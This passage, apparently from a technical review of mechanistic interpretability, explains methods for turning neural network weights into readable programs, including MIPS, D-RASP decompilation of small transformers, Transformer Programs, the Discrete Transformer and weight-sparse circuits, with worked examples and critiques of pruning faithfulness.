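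Accuracy falls as the weights become more natural, but the data sets also shrink, because each trained network took minutes of computing time, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributes to the fall. Even the networks in the last row are unusually easy cases, since training pushed each block's output towards the compiled version, while ordinary training rewards only the final output.

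Later researchers have mostly used Tracr to supply test cases. *TracrBench* collects 121 RASP programs, some written by people and some by language models, with their compiled weights. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains compiled algorithms into an existing language model, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses compiled networks converted into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. These make better tests than raw compiled weights. Lindner and colleagues say that success on raw compiled weights is a minimum bar, and a method that meets it may still fail on trained networks.

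### From a trained network to Python

MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) starts from networks that learned their own solutions. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) applied it to recurrent networks, which carry a vector called the hidden state from one step to the next. At each step, one small network computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current input, and another computes the output from the new hidden state.

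If the hidden state takes only a limited number of values, the network is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. Researchers had extracted such machines from recurrent networks before, as the journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), acknowledges. The result is a table, which can be long because a network that remembers two whole numbers between 0 and 99, for example, has 10,000 states. MIPS tries to detect that the states represent two numbers and to replace the table with a formula.

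1. **Find a small network.** MIPS searches about 75 million possible layouts, ordered by simplicity, and trains five networks for each layout it tries. It looks for the simplest one that makes no errors on a batch of 65,536 test examples.
2. **Simplify the weights.** Many different weights compute the same function. For example, one can multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix if the other weights undo the change. MIPS chooses a version with many zeros and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
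3. **Turn hidden states into bits or integers.** It runs the network on the training data and collects the hidden states. If they form 2^*b* clusters, it treats them as *b* bits. If they lie on an evenly spaced grid, it treats them as integers: the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. **Read off the machine.** The network is now a lookup table from bits or integers to bits or integers.
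5. **Fit formulas to the table.** For bits, MIPS picks the shortest of a few logical formulas. For integers, it tries a linear formula and then searches through all expressions of up to six symbols.
6. **Write the program.** It puts the formulas into a ready-made Python loop.

Step 3 works only for a few bits. MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits and 40,320 for three, but about 21 trillion for four.

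### Binary addition

For a network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which MIPS reads as two bits. Rewritten more compactly and with clearer names, the heart of the resulting program is:

```
digit, carry = 0, 0
for x, y in zip(s, t):
    digit, carry = carry ^ x ^ y, carry + x + y > 1
    result.append(digit)
```

Here `s` and `t` are the two numbers, lowest digit first, and `^` is XOR. At each step, `x` and `y` are the next digits of the two numbers. The bit `digit` is the output, which is part of the state only because the network computes its output from there. The other bit, `carry`, is all the program needs to remember. The sum 011 + 001, or 3 + 1, goes like this:

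| Step | Carry in | Digits | Ones in total | Output digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output, read from the last step to the first, is 100 in binary, or 4. This is the method children learn at school, and MIPS found it without anyone inspecting the network.

The program is also easy to prove correct. Checking eight cases confirms that, at every step, the old carry plus x and y equals the new digit plus twice the new carry. By induction, after *k* steps, the numbers formed by the two inputs' lowest *k* digits sum to the output so far plus 2^*k* times the carry. This holds for every *k*, so the loop would add numbers of any length.

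The proof that Michaud and colleagues checked in Dafny is narrower. They translated the program and added the necessary assertions by hand, and Dafny verified that the program matches ordinary addition on ten-digit binary numbers, except that any carry out of the tenth digit is dropped, so 1111111111 + 1 gives 0. There are only 2^20 (about a million) pairs of such numbers, so a computer could test both the program and the network on every pair and establish whether they agree on all permitted inputs. With 64-digit numbers there are 2^128 pairs, which is too many to test exhaustively.

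### Successes and failures

MIPS produced a Python program that was always correct in testing for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had dropped any task that their networks failed to learn, so in the other 30 cases the network had learned the task but MIPS failed to extract a correct program. They also gave GPT-4 Turbo examples of each task and asked it for a program. It solved 30 tasks but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

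MIPS was more successful on the simplest networks. Fourteen of the 32 tasks it solved require only copying a current or earlier element or summing elements. In 23 of the 62 networks, both parts are linear, with no ReLU neurons. MIPS solved 21 of these and 11 of the other 39.

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. Sometimes noise puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table. A person can still guess the formula, but MIPS needs one that fits exactly. This happened in the task of computing the difference between the absolute values of neighbouring numbers. In other cases the network computes with continuous quantities and has no distinct states to find, as in the tasks of finding which number has appeared most often.

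Some failures probably occur just because MIPS searches only for short formulas. It recovered a program for addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, although the method of addition is the same and the base-3 network was tiny and had no measurable error. In base 3, an output digit is the remainder when carry + x + y is divided by 3. In MIPS's notation, that formula has seven symbols, one more than the search allows. A search that allowed longer formulas might find it.

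Programs look harder to recover from networks that compute running totals modulo *n*, where the total returns to 0 on reaching *n*. MIPS succeeded for *n* = 3 but failed for *n* = 4 to 8, though the formula is equally short in every case. The network's hidden state was a single number for *n* = 3, but the smallest network found for *n* = 8 had a hidden state of 67 numbers. The program for *n* = 8 needs to remember only one of eight values, so the difficulty lies in how the network stores that value.

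A correct program can still be awkward to read. The program for the logical AND of two bits should be a single operation, but its update rule has six clauses. One bit of its state sometimes records whether the previous pair of digits was 0, 0, which never affects the output. If the network also carries this unused information, the long program describes it more faithfully than "x and y" would. Someone who only wants to know what the network computes doesn't need the extra detail.

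MIPS shows that software can turn learned weights into correct code without human interpretation. But all of its networks were small, with at most 81 numbers in the hidden state, and processed lists of 10 or 20 elements. Michaud and colleagues leave transformers and much larger networks to future work. The clusters are the main obstacle, because a language model represents many features at once and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty independent yes-or-no features give more than a million possible states, most of which might never occur in the data that MIPS would use to find them.

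## Decompiling trained transformers into short programs

MIPS works only when a network's hidden states fall into a few clusters or onto a regular grid. Huang and colleagues avoid this requirement by rewriting a transformer's weights as an exact but enormous program, then deleting every part that the network's behaviour doesn't depend on. Their networks share GPT-2's design but are tiny, with one to four layers, one to four heads per layer and a residual stream of 16 to 256 dimensions. Each learned a single task by ordinary training, whereas the Discrete Transformer and similar models are designed to be easy to convert into code.

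The method also tests a conjecture about length generalisation, the ability of some transformers trained on short inputs to handle longer ones correctly. Earlier work suggested that this happens on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. But trained transformers may not use such a program even when one exists, so the most direct evidence for the conjecture would be finding the program in their weights.

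### A language that mirrors attention

The target language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), starts with two variables. At each position, `token` is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token is there, and `pos` marks the position's number in the same way. Programs build everything else from four operations:

- `select` scores pairs of positions. If q is a variable at the current position and k is a variable at an earlier one, the score is qᵀAk, where the matrix A is part of the program. When both variables are `token`, this simply looks up one entry in a table with a row and a column for every token. A simpler form scores k alone.
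- `aggregate` adds up one or more sets of scores and converts them into weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e^score. It then averages a variable over the current and earlier positions with those weights.
- `element_wise_op` is RASP's elementwise operation, which corresponds to an MLP.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to score each possible output token. The program sums these scores to make its prediction.

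In the original RASP, `select` either picks a position or ignores it. D-RASP allows any weighting, as real attention does, which makes an exact translation possible. A matrix may be as simple as `k==q`, which means "attend to the same token", or it may be a large table of learned numbers, so a short program is not always easy to read.

### The exact translation

The residual stream entering the first layer is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the token and position embedding tables. An attention head multiplies this vector by a query matrix Q at one position and by a key matrix K at another, and the dot product of the two results is the attention score. Expanding this product gives four terms: token-token, token-position, position-token, and position-position. Each term becomes a `select` line. The matrix in the token-token line is EᵀQᵀKE, which anyone can calculate from the weights. Its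 rows and columns correspond to tokens, so the residual stream's unlabelled dimensions no longer appear.

The head then averages tokens and positions using the resulting weights, which creates two new variables. After the layer, the stream is still a sum of known matrices times known variables, so the same expansion works for every later layer and the output. Huang and colleagues prove by induction that, under one condition, the finished program computes exactly the same function as the transformer.

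The condition concerns layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP. It subtracts the mean of a vector x and divides by the standard deviation, and the theorem assumes that a constant can take the divisor's place:

```
original:     (x - mean) / sqrt(variance + ε) * γ + β
replacement:  (x - mean) * γ' + β
```

Here ε, γ, β and γ' don't depend on the input. The expansion doesn't work with the original division because the divisor depends on all the terms at once. Real networks satisfy the assumption only approximately, if at all. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to satisfy it with little loss of performance.

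Even when the assumption holds, the program grows exponentially with depth. Each head copies every existing variable, so a layer with four heads multiplies the number of variables by five. The MLP then doubles it if each of its inputs gets a separate line. The program starts with 2 variables and has 20 after one layer, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000 after the next three. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables it receives. In the fourth layer, that comes to 4 × 2,000², or 16 million lines. The whole four-layer program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network.

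### Finding the part that matters

Huang and colleagues prune in three rounds, without ever writing out the full, unpruned program. They start with whole connections between heads, MLPs and embeddings, then separate the surviving connections into paths, and finally split the attention scores into individual `select` lines. Each connection has a trainable gate that can replace it with a learned constant. Training minimises the difference between the outputs of the pruned and original networks, plus a penalty for every open gate. A heavier penalty gives a shorter but less faithful program, so they try many penalties and keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90 per cent.

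This threshold is strict for tasks with long answers, because a single disagreement spoils the match. If an answer has 100 tokens and disagreements are independent, matching 90 per cent of whole answers requires agreement on about 99.9 per cent of individual predictions. However, the test inputs are random strings of up to 150 tokens, so they rarely include unusual cases.

The surviving lines still contain learned matrices and functions. The method tries replacing them with entries from a small library and keeps each replacement if agreement stays high enough. The library's matrices include `k==q`, `k==q-1` (the previous position) and uniform attention. Its functions include one that leaves the input unchanged and one that "hardens" it, putting a 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere. The method then pushes the remaining matrices towards zeros and whole numbers, and a person uses heat maps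 to interpret whatever is left.

In the published programs, the library accounts for only 34 per cent of `select` operations, 30 per cent of `project` operations and 19 per cent of the functions that represent MLPs. A D-RASP program runs without the original transformer, but most of these programs still contain pieces of it, either learned tables or small neural networks.

Replacement can also make a program less faithful. Agreement after all the steps averages 95 per cent, but it fell from 94 to 86 per cent for one counting program, and from 92 to 80 per cent for a program that finds the more common bit in each of three interleaved strings. Both count as successes because they met the threshold after pruning. For each task, though, a second network yielded a final program with agreement above 90 per cent.

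### Finding the most frequent letter

One task is to read a string of letters and output the commonest. Without its special rules for markers, the recovered program is:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the string "o b r o", preceded by a start marker and followed by a divider, where the network must give its answer. The empty list in the first line means there are no scores, so all six positions get equal weight and `a1` is a table of frequencies: 2/6 for "o" and 1/6 each for "b", "r" and the two markers. The matrix `inp==out` multiplies each letter's frequency by 10,000, passes the result to the same letter in the output, and drops the markers. "o" scores about 3,333 and the other two letters about 1,667, so softmax gives "o" practically all the probability. Even in a string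 of 150 letters, a letter that occurs just once more than any other scores about 66 higher, which is enough for softmax to pick it almost with certainty.

The one-layer network with the 56-line translation and the four-layer network with the 16-million-line translation both reduce to essentially this program. A reader can quickly see from it that the order of the letters doesn't matter, which nobody could establish by testing every string.

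The program decompiled from the one-layer network agrees with it on 99 per cent of inputs and gets nearly 100 per cent of answers right. The network is right 98.4 per cent of the time on strings of 101 to 150 letters. Most of the disagreements are therefore probably the network's mistakes, which the program doesn't reproduce. The program shows how the network usually succeeds, but an auditor would learn little from it about when the network fails.

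### Copying a list

A second network learned to copy a list in which no token occurs twice. In simplified form, its program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(a2, op=(inp==out))
logits2 = project(op=(out==stop))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

The first two lines store the previous token at every position. The next two find the position whose previous token equals the current token, and fetch the token there. For the list 14, 23, 6, 9, the variables look like this once the network has produced the first token of its copy:

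| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | divider | 14 |
| `a1` (previous token) | none | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | divider |

At position 7 the current token is 14. Only position 3 has 14 as its previous token, so the program fetches the token there, 23, and outputs it. The same lines fetch 6 when 23 is the current token, and 9 when 6 is. To start the copy, a special rule makes the program look up the position after the start marker when the current token is the divider. After the final 9, the lookup finds the divider, which the projection ignores, so the small constant score for "stop" in `logits2` is the highest and the copy ends.

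The program also shows why the tokens must be unique. In the list 14, 23, 14, 9, two positions follow a 14, so the lookup would return an even mixture of 23 and 9. For lists in which only the *pairs* of neighbouring tokens are unique, a network that copies them has a longer program that matches two tokens at once.

Huang and colleagues report that the copying program gets essentially every answer right but matches the network on only 94 per cent of inputs. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the network is also at least 99 per cent correct in every length range they tested.

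### From circuits to programs

A circuit for this network would need connections from every position to the output, because the pair of tokens that determines the next output could be anywhere in the list. A circuit for lists of 100 tokens would need many more connections than one for lists of four. The program covers all these connections with one `aggregate` line, which treats the position as a variable. It also assigns an operation to each remaining part, whereas a circuit shows only which parts matter and leaves a person to work out what they do.

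Programs also omit details of where a mechanism sits in the network. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on the most-frequent-letter task, identical except for their random starting weights. Pruning left seven different graphs of connections, but all ten networks yielded the same program. Four of the eight tasks they tested this way yielded fewer distinct programs than graphs.

The program describes an algorithm for inputs of any length, but the evidence that the network follows it covers only inputs of up to 150 tokens. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have shown only partial length generalisation. The network may therefore fail to copy a list of 10,000 tokens, even though the program would succeed.

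### Which networks decompiled

All the networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues count a network as generalising if it is at least 90 per cent correct on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and counting, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For the languages, the network must predict at each step which tokens could legally come next.

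| Tasks | Generalised | Generalised and decompiled | Didn't generalise | Didn't generalise but decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were addition, copying strings with repeated tokens, and parity (determining whether a string has an even number of 1s). The correlation between generalising and being decompilable also holds within tasks. Across 31 networks and training checkpoints for the algorithmic tasks, decompilation succeeded for all 13 that generalised and none of the other 18.

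These are favourable cases, because for each task Huang and colleagues trained networks with many settings and kept the one that generalised best. When they retrained ten counting networks from different random starts, only one generalised, and only one decompiled.

One program recognises D4, the language of properly nested brackets at most four deep. Its single `aggregate` line computes what fraction of the string so far consists of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Because the start marker occurs exactly once, its fraction equals the share of the string taken up by a single bracket. The network allows another opening bracket only if the fraction of opening brackets minus that of closing brackets is less than four times the start marker's fraction, that is, only if fewer than four brackets are open. This rule is the researchers' interpretation of a learned function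 after trying it on sample inputs. The program contains only the function, which has no readable formula.

Decompilation can also reveal changes in a network's method that don't show up in its accuracy. At training step 3,300, the network for copying lists with unique pairs was nearly perfect up to length 150, and its program matched the two tokens with separate `select` lines and added the scores. The final network was about as accurate, but its program first combined each run of three tokens into a single variable with an entry for every possible triple.

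### Does failure mean there is no short program?

Huang and colleagues argue that their method fails on networks that don't generalise because these networks use tangled heuristics rather than a short program. They regard this failure as a finding about transformers rather than a weakness of the method. Alternatively, these networks may contain short programs that the method misses.

Some of the failures are inconclusive because the networks had barely learned their tasks. The addition network was right on only half the inputs even at training lengths. A better test uses six networks that were at least 99.4 per cent correct up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs. When Huang and colleagues looked for programs that matched the networks only up to length 50, three of the six could be decompiled. For those three, the original failure came from trying to reproduce erratic behaviour on long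 inputs, and a simpler mechanism did exist for inputs up to length 50. The other three still could not be decompiled, which supports Huang and colleagues' interpretation.

The five languages on which networks generalised but did not decompile are stronger evidence for the alternative. The method succeeded on nested brackets with depth limits of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for a limit of 3. A short program for depth 3 certainly exists, because it only requires changing the four in the D4 rule to a three. The network might not use that program, but it has one layer and one head, so even its unpruned translation would have only 13 lines if layer normalisation were linear. That assumption failed, and D-RASP has no convenient way to express the division in layer normalisation. With an extra operation for the division, a program of about that length would exist, although it might still contain an unreadable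 function.

Theory can help separate these cases. C-RASP is a related language whose programs count earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, with rounded numbers and no `pos` variable, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that if a C-RASP program exists for a task, length generalisation is guaranteed under an idealised model of training. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides whether any given regular language, meaning one that a finite-state machine can recognise, has a C-RASP program.

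Nested brackets with a depth limit have a C-RASP program, but another of the five languages, `{0,1,2}*02*`, does not. It contains the strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0, so a network has to remember one symbol across any number of 2s. Decompilation failed, as the theory predicts. The network still scored 100 per cent at every length, but Huang and colleagues suspect that their test lacked hard cases. If they are right, the failed decompilation pointed to a weakness in the network that the test did not detect.

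The experiments with different random starts also weaken the link between generalisation and decompilation. For copying with unique pairs, all ten networks generalised but only seven were successfully decompiled. For the interleaved strings, none of the ten generalised, yet two were decompiled. Across all eight tasks, at least six of the 80 networks either generalised without being decompiled or were decompiled without generalising.

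Huang and colleagues accept that the method can miss a short program when layer normalisation isn't linear or when an MLP won't split into separate functions, but they consider this uncommon. The method failed on five of 14 generalising languages, so such misses may be more common than they think. A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence that a network has no short program, particularly if the network generalises. Running the method on networks with known programs, such as the more natural-looking ones derived from Tracr, and counting the misses would test this directly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) similarly concludes that benchmarks with circuits known by construction are the clearest source of correct answers for testing circuit-finding methods.

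### Prospects for language models

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model has a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, ranging from grammar to facts about the world. They find it more plausible that language models contain short sub-programs for particular tasks. One encouraging example is the copying program, which has the same structure as the induction heads that researchers have found in real language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Huang and colleagues leave the search for such sub-programs to future work.

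To prune a language model down to one sub-program, that search would require someone to choose inputs that represent the job. The result might depend on that choice, just as a circuit depends on its template. The small networks avoid this difficulty because each does one job, so its training task defines the inputs on which a program must match the network. The translation would also need changes, because most current language models encode positions differently from GPT-2.

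The closest later work on language models, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), replaces only some of a model's attention heads. Given a summary of a head's behaviour, a language model writes Python programs that predict, from the text alone, where the head will attend. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, with a median overlap of up to 70 per cent between predicted and real attention patterns on simple stories. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 16 per cent on average in the best case.

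The models also kept most of their performance on question-answering tests, so the programs evidently capture much of what those heads do. But the programs imitate attention patterns rather than translate the weights, and they have no effect without the rest of the model. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* reports that AI agents translated the weights of a small game-playing network into Python. However, Astra, one of the models that translated the weights, had written them to carry out a strategy, so they did not come from training.

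## Networks trained to be readable

When decompilation fails on an ordinary transformer, it is hard to tell whether the network lacks a short program or the method failed to find it. One way around this is to constrain a network before or during training so that what it learns is easier to read.

### Transformer Programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) built a transformer that converts directly into Python. As in Tracr's compiled networks, every variable has its own directions in the residual stream, and each part of the network performs one of a few simple operations. One kind of attention head uses a learned table to determine which values match, then copies a variable from the nearest matching position. Another kind counts the matching positions. Each MLP is a lookup table, and a final classifier adds up learned scores for each possible answer.

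Every head must also choose which variables to read. Training works by small adjustments, which all-or-nothing choices don't allow, so Friedman and colleagues train with weighted mixtures of the options. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the weight is spread. Gradually lowering it, which is called annealing, concentrates the weight on one option. After training, software keeps the option with the most weight for each choice and writes out the corresponding Python code.

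The programs got more than 99 per cent of tokens right on five of seven algorithmic tasks, with inputs of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for two bracket-matching tasks. The worst result was 76 per cent, for listing tokens in order of frequency. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. For many tasks people can write a perfect program by hand with the same operations, so Friedman and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to the training. On one real language task, labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, a program scored 76.1 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 70.5 for a small standard transformer.

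The programs are often hard to follow. One that sorts with over 99 per cent accuracy has about 300 lines, not counting the classifier's weights, and relies heavily on heuristics. For example, one head checks for a 1 when the program is filling the first two positions and for a 4 when it is filling later ones. Finding the digit raises the score for writing it in that position.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) shows how such code can help an auditor. One of the paper's programs labels each value in a list with the number of times it occurs. It got every answer right on a random test, but a solver that searches for violations of a specification found that the program answers six when given seven copies of the digit 4. One line of the code correctly counts seven, but the classifier has no label for seven because no training example had that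 answer.

Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. They ran each network on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols and found no errors. Longer inputs soon become impractical to check. On a related task, the solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of seven tokens, and for inputs of eight tokens it had not finished after eight hours.

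Larger programs were harder to analyse this way. The best baseline program for ranking values by frequency has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. It got 83 per cent of tokens right but only 16 per cent of whole answers. Lee and colleagues could trace individual mistakes but did not recover the full ranking algorithm. In one mistake, the code counts four 4s correctly, but the classifier's weights turn that count into a wrong answer.

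Replacing mixtures with definite choices can also destroy a solution. At one point in training, an addition network that still used mixtures gave the right answer 90.5 per cent of the time, but the program extracted from it at that point was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. The Python matches the final discrete network exactly, but that network may be much worse than the one with mixtures.

### The Discrete Transformer

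Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, aimed for formulas instead of lookup tables. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream at each position is a list of ordinary numbers. An attention head copies one number from one position, a small MLP typically turns two numbers into one, and the output is a weighted sum of everything on the list. Annealing again makes the choices definite, with the temperature falling from 10 to 0.1 during training. Extraction then has three stages:

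1. **Test hypotheses about the attention heads.** Software checks whether a head nearly always reads from a fixed distance back, or from the largest or smallest number in a recent window.
2. **Fit a formula to each MLP.** Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces the MLP's recorded outputs from its inputs.
3. **Assemble the program.** Starting from the output and working backwards, the software drops terms with very small weights and replaces each remaining number with its formula.

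One task is to compute the XOR of the current bit and the previous one. If `x` is the current bit and `p` the previous one, the extracted code amounts to:

```
v = 3.57*(p - 0.41)*(x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*v + 0.17*x + 0.17*p
```

This multiplies out and rounds to x + p − 2xp, which is the count of ones minus twice AND, since xp equals x AND p when both are bits. However, the formula for `v` comes from the four pairs of bits, the only inputs the MLP received. An MLP with ReLU neurons is piecewise linear and cannot multiply two numbers exactly, so the formula would not describe such an MLP on other inputs.

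Most tasks come from the benchmark for MIPS, the program-synthesis system for recurrent networks.

| Type of task | Tasks | Discrete Transformer's code always right in testing | MIPS's code always right in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-linear rules on whole numbers | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| Continuous quantities | 5 | typical error below 0.01 | not applicable |

In the four failures, the code was 99 per cent accurate on binary addition, 98 per cent on balanced parentheses, 67 per cent on division by 3 and 2 per cent on `magnetic`, a physics task. The benchmark favours the method, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search cannot express. The clearest advance is on continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle.

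A network's architecture affects which program it learns. A network that outputs the larger of two neighbouring numbers normally computes it in an MLP, as p + relu(x − p). When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to find and copy the larger number. For a simulated spring, the usual rule calculates each output from the two before it. When they hid those two outputs, the network learned an equivalent rule that uses the output three steps back. Scientists can use this control to get a particular kind of formula. But the extracted code reflects the designer's constraints as well as the task, so it can't show which method an ordinary transformer would learn.

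### Keeping one weight in a thousand

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) keeps most of the ordinary transformer but restricts its connections. The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

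With so few weights, a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (individual dimensions) of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many channels uses up scarce connections, so training favors giving each concept its own channel, which directly counteracts superposition.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing Python code. In one task, for example, it must choose between `in` and a colon depending on whether the code is a `for` loop or a `while` loop. For each task they pruned the model to a small circuit. Its nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes. Each node has an on-off switch, and switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training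 data.

A switch has no slope for training to follow, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. It learns the switch settings by jointly minimising the number of active nodes and the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct token less probability. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct token.

Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model (one with no weights forced to zero) that predicted its training data equally well. Deleting only a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task. These circuits are much more detailed than a diagram of attention heads because they go down to individual weights.

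### Closing a string

In one task, the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The opening tokens are `("` and `('`, and the mechanism goes roughly like this:

```
at every token:
    is_quote   = positive for (" and for ('
    quote_type = positive for (", negative for ('
at the last token:
    copied = quote_type, read from where is_quote is high
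    predict ") if copied is positive, ') if it is negative
```

Two neurons in the first MLP compute `is_quote` and `quote_type`. A later attention head uses `is_quote` to find the opening quotation mark and copies `quote_type` from there. The circuit's four main components (two neurons and two attention channels) have only 41 edges in the whole model, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that people could eventually find such a circuit by following its connections, without choosing a task first.

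A person wrote the code above as a summary. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, including the time to remove leftover nodes by hand. Another of these circuits tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and fetch the type.

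### Counting brackets by averaging

A third circuit decides whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the list is nested. The model needs to know how many brackets are open, but the circuit computes an average:

1. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels, which mark the token as an open bracket.
2. An attention head gives nearly equal weight to every token so far, so its output is the average of these marks. It writes this average to a single channel as the depth of the list.
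3. A second head acts as a threshold. If the depth is high enough, it raises the score for `]]`.

The average falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, so the circuit wrongly predicts `]`. The D4 program that Huang and colleagues recovered also uses fractions of brackets, but compares them with the start marker's share, which shrinks at the same rate.

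Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete, unpruned model. They also predicted the opposite error, in which unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list raise the average and the model closes the list with `]]`. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These tests are better evidence for the circuit than its low loss, because they confirmed predictions about inputs nobody had used to find it.

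In their simplified account, Gao and colleagues merged some components that seemed redundant and omitted 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges to the rest of the network. The six channels they kept have 283 edges, so this circuit would probably be difficult to trace without a task to guide the search.

### Small circuits can mislead

Pruning looks for a small set of nodes that gives the right answers, but the full model may rely on a different set. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks, but the advantage was weaker and less consistent on the third.

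Drori then pruned a model for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently create a behaviour as well as isolate an existing one.

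Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person named. The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. In such cases, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero. Their scores on the pruning data had not revealed that they followed the second rule.

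Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. Drori's results are also stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Still, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs and swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing. The bracket circuit deserves more trust than one supported only by a low loss.

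### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes what a weight does for one task, but the weight may do something else in other contexts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tries to explain single weights across a model's whole range of text. The method sets a weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to return True wherever the weight matters.

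Each function is tested by restoring the removed weight only at positions where the function returns True. This must recover at least 75 per cent of the performance lost by removing the weight, and restoring it at all other positions must recover at most 25 per cent. A function that returns True at more than half of all positions doesn't count. The best function must then keep working on new text.

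One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The label "detects numbers" would omit this difference.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
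| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

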